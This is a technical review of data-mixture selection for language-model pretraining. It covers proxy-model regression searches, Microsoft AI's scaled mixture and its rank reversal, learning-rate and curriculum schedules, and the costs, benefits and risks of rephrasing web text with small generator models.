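*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) sets the shares without choosing any target abilities. It trains a small reference model on an ordinary mixture, then trains a second small model and measures how far its loss on each source exceeds the reference model's. A large gap suggests that the second model can still learn more from that source. At every step, the method multiplies each source's weight by e^gap and rescales the weights to add up to one. If two sources start at 50% each and have gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, their new weights are 55% and 45%. The average weights over the run become the mixture for the large model.

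Xie and colleagues used small models with 280 million parameters to choose a mixture of the Pile's sources. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on that mixture reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The share of general web text in the mixture rose from 11% to 61%. But when they repeated the search with a billion-parameter model, a different collection of web pages gained the most weight, so the recommended mixture evidently depended on the size of the small model.

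The approach that most developers have described since then is RegMix, which uses many small models in place of one:

1. Draw several hundred random mixtures. Base them on the sizes of the sources, but vary them enough that some contain almost none of a given source and others contain a lot of it.
2. Train a small test model, or proxy, on each mixture.
3. Measure each proxy on the target, such as the loss on held-out web text.
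4. Fit a regression, which predicts the target from the shares.
5. Use the regression to score a huge number of new mixtures. Scoring a million takes less than ten seconds of processor time.
6. Average the 100 mixtures with the best predictions and train the large model on the result.

Liu and colleagues trained 512 small proxy models on a billion tokens each. Together, these runs took about 2% of the compute needed to train one billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. The mixture they chose this way beat all 64 mixtures they had tried at the larger size. It also matched or beat DoReMi's mixture, with a tenth of the compute spent on the search.

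Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested the individual steps while developing Olmo 3. The regression that worked best for them predicts the loss on each test separately as

loss = c + e^(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the sources, and the fit supplies c and the a's. Take an invented case with two sources, web text and code. If p is the share of code, the fitted formulas might be

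code loss = 0.2 + e^(−1 − 2p) and prose loss = 0.4 + e^(−1.5 + p).

| Share of code | Code loss | Prose loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 76% | 0.28 | 0.88 |

If the two losses count equally, the best share of code is about 40%. If code counts three times as much as prose, the best share is about 76%. But if the run takes 10 trillion tokens, only 1.5 trillion tokens of code exist, and the developer allows at most four passes over them, code can fill at most 4 × 1.5 ÷ 10, or 60%, of the run. The developer then has to use 60% instead of 76%. Chen and colleagues recommend applying such a cap only in the last step. When they also kept the proxies' mixtures within the cap, the regression was fitted to less varied data and the final mixture was worse.

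They also found that models did better when a penalty pulled the mixture back towards the natural sizes of the sources than when the mixture exactly minimised the fitted formula. This makes sense, because minimising the predicted loss can select mixtures whose predictions are low only by mistake.

The number of proxies needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3 × (m + 1) runs for m sources, so 64 sources need 195. Developers keep adding and revising datasets, and repeating the whole search after each change takes a lot of compute. Olmix therefore keeps the relative shares of the unchanged sources fixed and searches only for their combined share and the shares of the new ones. Over five updates, this took 74% fewer runs than repeating the whole search each time and kept 95% of the benefit.

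It is less clear how small a proxy can be. Chen and colleagues ranked the same mixtures using proxies and using billion-parameter models, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical. The correlation was only 0.73 for proxies with a million parameters and about 0.89 for those with 15 million or more. Liu and colleagues had reported 0.97 for predictions based on million-parameter proxies. A mislabelled size may explain part of the difference, because Chen and colleagues found that the public RegMix code builds models with closer to 15 million parameters.

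Very small models are also poor at mathematics and code, the subjects many developers care about most. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) argues that tiny test runs are inaccurate for these subjects because the models are trained too little, and proposes merging trained models instead. Another option is to use fewer, larger proxies. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes searches with about 60 proxies of roughly half a billion parameters, each trained on about 60 billion tokens. Each search therefore uses about 3.6 trillion tokens, seven times as many as Liu and colleagues used for their 512 proxies.

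### A mixture that won small and lost large

All these methods rely on the assumption that if one mixture beats another in small models, it will also do so in large ones. Liu and colleagues call this rank invariance. They tested it on models with up to a billion parameters and 25 billion training tokens, and it held up well.

It failed for Microsoft AI at a much larger scale. In an earlier model generation, the company wanted to know how much the pretraining mixture affects later reinforcement learning on code and science. It prepared two mixtures with different optimisation methods and different weightings of its tests. One was about half code. The other had much more science, and small models trained on it did better on held-out science text, as intended.

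Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing only the shares of the sources. Early in training, the science-heavy mixture again did better on science text, the subject it was designed for. The code-heavy mixture overtook it around the middle of the run and finished ahead.

Microsoft examined the losses on individual sources and found two that had good science content but many near-duplicates and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Over 20 trillion tokens, that is about 2.4 trillion compared with 60 billion. Microsoft suspects the two sources were very useful to small models, but their lack of variety made them less useful to a large one.

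This explanation fits the timing, since a repetitive source should be most useful early in a run. It also fits Kazdan and colleagues' finding that near-copies act more like exact copies as models become more capable. But Microsoft did not test it directly. The mixtures differed in many other ways, and the additional code may have helped with science in a long run. Repeating the science-heavy run with less of those two sources would distinguish between the two explanations, but it would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, nearly half the compute used to pretrain the final model.

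Whatever the cause, the reversal is a serious problem for any method that ranks mixtures at a single small scale. Suppose mixture A starts with a loss 1% lower than mixture B's, and that each tenfold increase in compute lowers A's loss by 3% and B's by 4%:

| Compute | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10× | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| 100× | 0.931 | 0.922 |

Experiments at the smallest scale would always favour A. Training a thousand more small models would only show more precisely which mixture is best for small models. The developer has to measure how quickly the results from each mixture improve with scale, by training models of several sizes.

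High rank correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover mixtures of very different quality, including some so bad that they would come last with any model. A developer near the end of a search is choosing between several good mixtures with nearly equal losses, where a small change in the order matters.

### Microsoft's search

For its current model, Microsoft AI still uses small models to find candidates, but it pays much more attention to how each candidate scales. It trained several thousand small models, with between 760 million and 4 billion active parameters, and scored each by the weighted target.

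Searching over hundreds of shares at once would need far too many runs, so Microsoft sorted its datasets into about ten categories and alternated between local and global searches. In a local search, it fixed the share of every category and varied the contents of one, for example by trading whole code files for pull requests. In a global search, it fixed the contents of each category and varied the categories' shares, for example by taking more science and PDFs and less of everything else. The method can miss a good mixture that requires changing contents and shares together, which is presumably why Microsoft ran several rounds.

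Microsoft let no dataset appear more than eight times, which is a loose cap. Chen and colleagues, whose work Microsoft cites for the cap, mostly used four, and in experiments by Jha and colleagues, small mixture-of-experts models were noticeably worse after four passes.

Microsoft then trained a few promising mixtures with about 2.8 times the compute of the global search runs, and the same candidate was still the best. This is encouraging, but a check at 2.8 times the compute could easily miss a reversal like the earlier one. That ranking reversed between 5 and 23 billion active parameters, which is about a 21-fold increase in compute if the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. The trends on the scaling ladder are therefore probably better evidence for the final choice.

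| Source | Share of the run | Average passes | Tokens used (trillions) | Unique tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 2.22 | 16.4 | 7.4 |
| Science and engineering | 15.8% | 2.17 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 5.28 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 1.65 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| PDFs | 4.7% | 0.53 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Web text | 14.9% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.06 | 0.5 | 8.1 |

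Each document counts only in the first row that fits it, so a French physics page is in the science row and a PDF about algebra is in the mathematics row.

The table shows that Microsoft repeated its code twice and its mathematics five times while leaving at least 3.6 trillion tokens of cleaned web text unused. So by Microsoft's own target, a second pass over code was worth more than a first pass over the rest of the web. A company that wanted a model to be good at conversation would probably have chosen a different mixture.

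Multilingual text was cut most, with only one token in sixteen used, partly because multilingual tests count for just 5% of the target. The cut may do less harm than you would expect. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) describes models trained on a trillion tokens, of which about 80 billion were carefully selected text in 13 languages other than English. In those languages, the models competed well with public models that had used 4 to 10 times as much compute. In separate experiments that paired English with one other language at a time, improving only the English text raised scores in 12 of the 13 other languages. Microsoft's 0.5 trillion multilingual tokens are a small share of its mixture but about six times as many as DatologyAI used, though they may be spread over more languages.

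### Marin's 200 buckets

Marin groups documents into 200 buckets by topic and quality, regardless of which dataset they came from, and sets a share for each bucket. According to Held, its software sets the boundaries between quality bands separately for prose, code and mathematics. The project then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the buckets' sampling rates. The rule from *Olmix* calls for at least 603 runs for 200 buckets, so Marin seems to have run enough.

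Pooling the datasets means that a new one adds text to existing buckets, so the number of shares to set stays the same. The new text does change the contents of the buckets, so the old regression may become less accurate. Pooling also has the disadvantage of giving two datasets in the same bucket the same sampling rate, even if one is better in a way that the quality score misses.

Marin's use of benchmarks as the target seems riskier than Microsoft's use of private text, because data selected for ten benchmarks did badly on 39 others in the BETR experiments. But Marin has published its proxy runs, so anyone can fit a different regression to them or choose a different target, which outsiders cannot do with Microsoft's several thousand runs.

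### Saving the best text for mid-training

The mixtures described so far stay fixed throughout training, but most developers now change the mixture for mid-training. Microsoft AI filters and reweights its pretraining corpus at this stage, without adding new sources. It raises science and mathematics from 21% to 35% of the tokens, keeps code at 55% and cuts everything else from 24% to 10%.

The filters are stricter than before. For reasoning, Microsoft mainly searches its PDFs for technically correct documents that contain analysis, not just lists of facts. It judges code files by the repository they came from. For example, it keeps a web page's layout file from one of the best repositories, where the file is usually part of a larger program, but removes one from a poor repository, where it is usually a stray page.

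Microsoft sets the shares within each category using microanneals, a technique from the Olmo project. A microanneal briefly continues training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, with extra text from one source. It takes far less compute than training from scratch, and it tests the source on a model that already has general knowledge, as models do in mid-training. Because it tests one source at a time, it provides little information about how sources interact.

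Mid-training also adds passes over text the model has already seen several times, so Microsoft looks for signs of memorisation. It takes two checkpoints from pretraining, measures how much the loss on held-out text from each source fell between them, and calculates the share of the fall that came from tokens the model predicts with near-certainty (a loss below 0.01, or a probability above 99%). For example, if the loss fell by 0.020 on each of two sources, and near-certain tokens account for 0.012 of the fall on one and 0.003 on the other, the shares are 60% and 15%. The first source then gets a stricter limit on repetition in mid-training.

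This is more informative than a single cap for every source because it reflects how the model has reacted to each one. But as Microsoft notes, a high fraction can also come from text with a very repetitive structure. For example, the closing lines of a standard form are easy to predict whether or not the model has memorised that particular form.

### The learning rate decides how much late data counts

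Whether to save the best text for last depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during training, because small steps at the end reduce the random error from training on one batch of text at a time. But with small steps, the model also learns less from the text it sees then.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs on this question. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion, including a fixed amount of mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. Saving it for the end was better when the learning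 rate was constant.

For example, suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero and mathematics makes up a tenth of the tokens. If all the mathematics comes at the end, the model learns from it at an average of 5% of the initial rate, compared with 50% if it is spread evenly over the stage. With a constant learning rate, late text doesn't have this disadvantage, and the model has less time to forget it.

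The best results came from keeping the learning rate high when mathematics was added to the training data and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 comparisons, this beat both a constant learning rate and a decay that began as soon as mathematics was added. For the 630-million-parameter model, the best decay took up the last 40% of the period with mathematics if the share of mathematics jumped to its final level at once, and the last 20% if the share rose gradually. Mixture-of-experts models did best with decays half as long.

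The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a simpler test, which raised the share of curated text in the last 10% of training. The extra curated text helped when the learning rate stayed constant until that final part and then fell, and this run scored best of the four compared. With the common cosine schedule, in which the learning rate has already fallen a long way by that point, the extra curated text slightly lowered the score.

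A developer can also change the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Smaller batches give more updates from the same text, but each update is noisier. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models good text as text with less random error. In their theory, the noise in an update is proportional to σ² ÷ b, where σ² is the error variance of the text and b is the batch size. If curated text has a quarter of the variance, the developer can cut the batch to a quarter and get four times as many updates, each as noisy as before.

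The recipe is to shrink the batch when the good text arrives, keep it small for a while, and enlarge it again at the end. In a test on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters and 108 billion tokens of mid-training, average accuracy was 1.70 points higher than with a schedule that holds the learning rate constant and then lowers it, and 2.98 points higher than with a cosine schedule. The theory is a simplification because it treats dull text as if it were text with random errors, but the gain on a real model is respectable.

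Microsoft's recipe goes against most of this advice. It keeps the batch size constant, and its mid-training starts at a tenth of the peak learning rate and ends at a two-hundredth. Better schedules might therefore get more out of the same text. However, Microsoft's mid-training uses 3.55 trillion tokens, over 30 times as many as Zhu and colleagues used, and the best schedule may be different at that length. Microsoft did find that lowering the learning rate only to a tenth of its peak during pretraining, instead of the more usual hundredth, gave better results after reinforcement learning.

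The very end of a run may not be the best place for good text. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) proposes measuring the finished model's loss on the training text from each point in the run. The loss is lowest where training had the strongest lasting effect on the model. When the learning rate falls in steps, that point can come well before the end. The researchers inserted the same good text into different tenths of a run and got the best result from the tenth where the loss was lowest. Developers can predict the shape of this loss curve from the training settings, so they can choose where to put the good text in advance. The researchers used the method to improve a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens.

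### Sorting the whole of pretraining

If good text is worth more late in training, a developer might sort the entire corpus from worst to best. Training in a deliberate order is called curriculum learning, and earlier attempts at it in pretraining brought little benefit. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, attribute much of this to the learning rate, which is usually lowered during training. Sorting by quality clearly beat random order when the rate was constant, but the advantage shrank with the usual decay because the best text came when the update steps were smallest.

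One suggestion is to lower the learning rate less. Another is to keep it constant and average the parameters of the last few checkpoints, which cancels out some of the random error, as lowering the learning rate normally does. With these changes, a sorted corpus beat a shuffled one by 1.64% on benchmarks, for models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens.

Some small open models use this method. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a model trained on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090, sorts the text within each source without changing each source's share of the data. The *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) does the same but only in the last three phases of training, because a long stretch of the worst text at the start could make an untrained model unstable. Sorting within each source also avoids comparing quality scores that datasets define differently.

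The mixture can change during training without any sorting of documents. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extends RegMix by recording the proxies' losses throughout training as well as at the end, and uses them to predict the best mixture for each stage. For a billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, the changing mixture did better than RegMix's fixed one across 13 tasks, even with a quarter as many proxies.

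There is less support for ordering text by difficulty. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty, using Pythia models. All the models went through the same phases of learning. Ordered text made training more stable in the smaller models, but the differences narrowed as the models grew. Sorting also changed when each of the Pile's sources appeared, so even the effects on small models may not be due to difficulty. Results on introducing languages in stages are also mixed. DatologyAI cites one study that favours starting with the languages that have the most text and another that found no real benefit from staging.

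The evidence is therefore better for ordering by quality, provided that the learning rate is still high when the best text arrives. But the experiments are small, and even the longest, the 900-billion-token run, is about a thirtieth of the length of Microsoft's pretraining. Given the reversal at 23 billion parameters, the best order for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

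## Rewriting existing text with a model

Microsoft had so little mathematics data that it trained on it five times. Another option is to have a language model rewrite each document in different words or a different format, and to train on the new versions alongside the original. Researchers call this rephrasing. Unlike exercises or textbooks that a model writes from its own knowledge, rephrased text should take all its facts from the source document.

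### How it works

A developer usually proceeds like this:

1. Choose source documents, mostly ones that a quality filter already rates highly.
2. Choose the formats, for example question-and-answer pairs, textbook passages, dialogues or summaries.
3. Give each document to a generator, the model that does the rewriting, along with a short instruction. The generator is usually small, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters.
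4. Discard failed outputs, such as empty ones or ones that repeat a phrase over and over.
5. Mix the rest with ordinary web text, often in about equal parts.

Here is an invented example. The source is a blog post:

> ok so lots of you asked about the pasta!! up at the hut (2,400 m) water boils at about 92 °C not 100, less air pressing down on it. so it takes AGES, give it 3 or 4 min extra. Packing list HERE | Share | 14 comments

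Asked for a question and its answer, a generator might produce:

> Why does pasta take longer to cook in a mountain hut? At 2,400 metres the air pressure is lower, so water boils at about 92 °C instead of 100 °C. The pasta sits in cooler water and needs three or four more minutes.

The rewrite keeps the facts, removes the clutter, and puts the explanation after a question, as in a chatbot conversation.

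### From one corpus to trillions of tokens

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) popularized the method. It used Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to rewrite the web corpus C4 in four styles. Training for 85 billion tokens with rephrased text worked about as well as training on 300 billion tokens of web text alone, according to *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a 2026 lecture by Tramel, an NVIDIA researcher.

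NVIDIA then applied the idea on a much larger scale. Its Nemotron-CC corpus, by Su and colleagues, has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion generated by a model. NVIDIA treated each page according to its quality. Moonshot also used rephrasing for Kimi K2. Tramel reports that in Moonshot's test, training once on each of ten different rewrites of a text worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite.

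*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account from a company. It comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. The pipeline starts with a high-quality part of DCLM's corpus and combines many kinds of rewriting. Some change the format, some make the tone more like a teacher's, and others reorganise the content to make it denser. DatologyAI compared the result with other synthetic corpora by training models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. For the rival corpora, 40% of the tokens were synthetic and the rest came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus.

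| Training text | Average on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| RedPajama alone | 56.6% |
| With question-and-answer rewrites of RedPajama | 58.4% |
| With Cosmopedia, textbooks and stories that a model wrote from topic prompts | 58.6% |
| With Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 63.7% |

The BeyondWeb model needed 23.2 billion training tokens to match the RedPajama model's final score, 7.7 times fewer than the RedPajama model used. It needed 2.7 times fewer to match the model trained on Nemotron-CC's synthetic text. The second comparison is more informative because RedPajama is a weak baseline. Neither comparison isolates the effect of rewriting, because the corpora also started from different source text.

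The factor of 7.7 also leaves out the compute used to generate the text. Tramel adds it, assuming an 8-billion-parameter generator and counting all 23.2 billion tokens as generated. Training and generation together then use 17% of the compute used for the RedPajama run, so the saving shrinks to a factor of about six.

### Why rewritten text can beat the original

It is surprising that rewriting should help at all, since it adds no new source material. *BeyondWeb* includes a series of smaller tests that help to explain it. Each model had about a billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. In most of the runs, half of that was the same 10 billion tokens of good web text, and only the other half changed:

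| Other half of the training text | Average on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| 10 billion more tokens of good web text | 46.2% |
| Summaries | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1% |
| Rewrites of ordinary web text | 48.6% |
| Rewrites of the same good web text | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb's full method | 50.4% |

Replacing the repeated text with fresh text gained 0.7 points, while replacing it with rewrites of itself gained 3.7. So the benefit of rewriting can't come mainly from avoiding exact repetition.

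One likely reason rewriting helps is that a model can use a fact more easily after training on it in several forms. A model that predicts the next token learns in one direction. The sentence "at 2,400 metres, water boils at 92 °C" trains it to produce the temperature from the altitude, and a rewrite that starts with the temperature trains the reverse. Tramel cites an experiment by Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) in which a generator turned source facts into study materials such as timelines, concept maps and memory aids. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these materials recalled rare facts as well as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

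Format probably matters too. People mostly use language models by asking them things, yet only about 3.7% of RedPajama consists of conversations, question-and-answer pages and similar pages. But when Maini, Dorna and colleagues raised the share of such pages to 50%, without any rewriting, the score rose by only 0.9 points, and a share of 20% was enough to get most of that gain.

Rewriting also removes clutter and packs more information into each token. Simple summaries by an 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.2 points above repeated text and almost matched Cosmopedia, whose text came from a much larger generator. None of these causes alone accounts for the whole gain. The generator may also add knowledge of its own. Maini, Dorna and colleagues raise this possibility about one of their tests, in which the generator continued web pages instead of rewriting them, but it could apply to rewriting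 too.

### Which formats work best

In most papers on rephrasing, researchers test one recipe against a baseline they chose. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many recipes under the same conditions, generating over a trillion tokens. In the main experiments, they used a one-billion-parameter model to rewrite high-scoring pages from FineWeb, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original.

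| Format of the rewritten half | Average score on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No rewriting, only high-scoring FineWeb pages | 11.82 |
| Textbook-like passages | 11.81 |
| Summary | 13.01 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Varied question-and-answer pairs, from Nemotron-CC | 14.58 |
| Table with a question about it | 14.83 |
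| Mathematical word problem with a worked solution | 15.31 |

Niklaus and colleagues use DCLM's corpus, which scored 13.77 without rewriting, as their baseline and conclude that most older prompts add little. This seems too harsh, because seven of the eight older prompts gained more than a point over the source pages.

The more structured formats clearly did better on these tests, but the tests may favour them. With the best generator, the table format scored 18.7 points above DCLM on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a given passage. That gain alone raises the average across the 12 tests by about 1.6 points. The same format scored below DCLM on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against confusing better data with data that looks like the benchmark.

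The original web text was necessary for most formats. With rewritten text alone, the score for tutorials fell from 14.30 to 12.32, and the score for question lists from 14.45 to 13.12. The score for word problems fell by only 0.11. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the proportions, every share of synthetic text from 10% to 90% beat the baseline, and 60% to 80% gave the best results. Tramel recommends less, about one-third rephrased text, citing a study by Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) of over 1,000 models, in which that mixture made training five to ten times faster. The generators, prompts and tests all differed between the two studies, so it is hard to say which share a large run should use.

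Rewriting can also salvage pages that a filter would discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of the high-scoring FineWeb text with rewrites of low-scoring pages, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. With rewrites of high-scoring pages, it reached 14.30. *BeyondWeb* reports the same two findings. A developer can therefore rewrite a mediocre page instead of keeping it as it is or discarding it, though it takes compute to run the generator.

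### Why a small generator is enough

If the generator had to supply the knowledge, a stronger one should produce much better training text. In practice the gains stop early. Niklaus and colleagues had five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 write word problems, then trained models of four sizes on the results:

| Size of the trained model | Generator: 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
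|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator is clearly worse. Above a billion parameters there is no steady trend, and many of the remaining differences could be chance, since scores vary by up to about half a point between otherwise identical runs. The largest model in the table gained a lot from a generator with a sixth of its parameters. In *BeyondWeb*, scores levelled off at a slightly larger generator size, with generators of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters leading to scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%.

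A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it generates training text. Maini, Dorna and colleagues compared four generators with 7 to 14 billion parameters. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores but produced the best training text by a small margin. Among the small generators that Niklaus and colleagues tried, SmolLM2 did best by at least a point, probably because its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks.

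Complicated instructions are an exception. An older prompt from the REWIRE project tells the generator to act as an expert and plan before rewriting. With that prompt, a 4-billion-parameter generator beat a 1-billion-parameter one by 0.86 points.

Small experiments like these can't show whether a 3-billion-parameter generator would still help a frontier model trained on 20 trillion tokens. The generators were small, but they were finished models that had trained on far more text than the roughly 20 billion tokens given to the models they were helping, and in that sense had learned more.

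### Trinity's eight trillion tokens and their cost

At least one large open model depends on rephrasing. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, February 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, which the American company Arcee AI trained with two partners. One partner, DatologyAI, prepared all the pretraining data and generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it. About 6.5 trillion of these were web text rewritten with methods that build on BeyondWeb, about 1 trillion were multilingual text, and about 800 billion were code. The full mixture held 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on a sample of 17 trillion with the same proportions. If all the synthetic text went into the mixture, it made up about 40%.

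Writing a token takes a generator about two operations per parameter. The report's account of the data doesn't give the generator's size, but 3 billion parameters is a reasonable guess, since that is roughly where *BeyondWeb*'s gains level off. The generation then cost

2 × (3 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs,

and the training run that used the text cost

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

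Generation would therefore add a little under 4% to the training compute. The generator must also read each source document, which takes about as many operations per token as writing. If the sources are as long as the rewrites, the added compute doubles to about 7%. An 8-billion-parameter generator would raise it to about 19%, and with a 70-billion-parameter one, the rewriting would take more compute than the training.

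Operation counts understate the processor time needed to generate text. A model writes one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. When Niklaus and colleagues built FinePhrase, their public dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter generator wrote about 9,200 tokens per second on each H100 graphics processor. That is roughly 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, or 3% of the chip's peak, whereas Microsoft AI kept its training runs above 20%. By this rough comparison, generating Trinity's synthetic text might have taken a fifth or a quarter as much processor time as the training run.

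Rewriting 8 trillion tokens with a small model would still be fairly cheap. FinePhrase took about 14,700 GPU-hours, so 8 trillion tokens at the same speed would take about 240,000. At the rental price of $2.50 to $3.00 an hour that Tramel assumes, that is $600,000 to $730,000. Tramel's own estimate for a 3-billion-parameter generator, $14 to $35 per billion tokens, gives a total of $110,000 to $280,000. That looks optimistic, since FinePhrase's measured speed implies a higher cost even with a smaller model. A large generator needs far more compute per token. REWIRE used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and took about 352,000 GPU-hours to write 400 billion tokens.

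### Invented facts and uniform style

A generator can introduce errors when it rewrites text. Suppose it had been told to turn the blog post about pasta into a mathematical word problem. It would have to invent a fact, perhaps that the boiling point of water falls by one degree Celsius for every 300 metres of altitude. That happens to be close to the truth, but nothing in the process checks it. Mohri and colleagues were most worried by errors that look just like true text.

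Random errors may do little harm. If a generator rewrites a page ten times and garbles a date once, the correct date still outnumbers the wrong one. Systematic errors are worse, because a generator that replaces an unusual but true detail with a more common one will probably do it in most of the rewrites, and the wrong detail will then appear more often than the true one.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens or how much it matters. Niklaus and colleagues note that outputs in the right format could still contain wrong arithmetic or stray from the topic. Only 68% of a sample of 1,000 word problems written by SmolLM2 had a complete solution. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text did better than those trained on text from Qwen 3, which followed the instructions every time. Either such flaws barely lower benchmark scores or something else outweighed them.

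Niklaus and colleagues think that variety matters in rewritten text. In a sample of 10,000 texts, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the word "Problem:", while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. They call this kind of repetition template collapse. Across their tests, more rigid formatting went with lower scores, although the correlation was weak, at −0.29. A developer who filters rewritten text strictly for correct format could therefore make the dataset worse by removing its variety.

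Rewriting text in a single style seems to do more harm in longer training runs. In *BeyondWeb*'s comparisons, question-and-answer rewrites gave an early lead over ordinary web text, but that lead stopped growing, while the lead from mixed styles kept growing. The longest of these runs trained a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

Rewriting can also disguise leaked test questions. Niklaus and colleagues searched for word sequences shared with benchmarks and found matches in 735 documents per billion tokens of rewritten text, slightly fewer than the 841 in its source. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that such searches miss most reworded questions, so the lower count is weak evidence that the rewritten text contains fewer leaked questions.

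### Rare content and model collapse

Generators also tend to overproduce typical text, so rare content can disappear. The best-known warning is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who trained a model, trained a new model on text the first had generated, and repeated the cycle. Over the generations, the text lost its rare content and became more uniform, an effect they called model collapse.

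This can happen even if the models make no mistakes. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents and only one mentions a certain fact. A perfect model of this corpus writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the new documents replace the old ones, the fact is then lost permanently. After ten rounds of modeling and replacing the corpus, the chance that the fact has been lost is about 84%.

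The calculation also shows that the fact can't disappear if the developer adds the new documents to the old ones, because the original mention stays in the corpus. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this point in April 2024 in response to an earlier version of Shumailov's paper, and as Tramel summarises it, mixing in real data prevents the collapse. Rephrasing as developers practise it differs even more from Shumailov's experiment, because it starts from human documents, usually runs for a single round and keeps original web text in the mixture. In Kang's experiments, rephrased text caused no degradation, though a large share of textbook-style synthetic text did.

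If a developer keeps an original document and adds ten bland rewrites, a fact that survives only in the original is still a smaller part of the corpus than before, so a model may learn it less well. The web also contains a growing number of AI-written pages, so a developer who rewrites a new crawl is often putting some of the text through a model for the second or third time without knowing it.

### Judging synthetic text in groups

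Rewrites resemble one another, so it is hard to choose among them by scoring each one separately. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong) tested this in October 2026. It defines a text's individual score as the change in a model's loss on a small reference set when that text is added to the training data. A group's score is the change in loss when the whole group is added at once.

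Jiao and Xiong assembled groups of 5,120 rewritten web texts that had almost the same average individual score but different contents. Some groups came from a single cluster of similar texts and others from as many as 20, and their group scores differed widely. Jiao and Xiong then continued training a 400-million-parameter model on groups chosen by each method. Choosing by group score gave an average of 32.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 31.2% for individual scores and 30.9% for a random choice.

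Nearly all of that lead comes from SQuAD, where the score was 16.2% instead of 10.3%. On the other seven tests, both methods averaged 34.2%. With groups twice as large, the SQuAD advantage disappeared and the overall lead was about half a point, so the pretraining result is suggestive at best. In a separate test on reinforcement learning with synthetic problems, group scores also led by one to two points.

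A second experiment, closer to what developers do, compared selection methods that score texts one at a time, including FineWeb-Edu's classifier, with methods that consider how texts relate to each other. The two kinds of method differed little on multiple-choice tests, but those that considered relations did better on tests where the model has to write an answer. When the pool held 50 rewrites of every source document, one of these methods improved by 4.7% after Jiao and Xiong tripled the weight it gives to relations.

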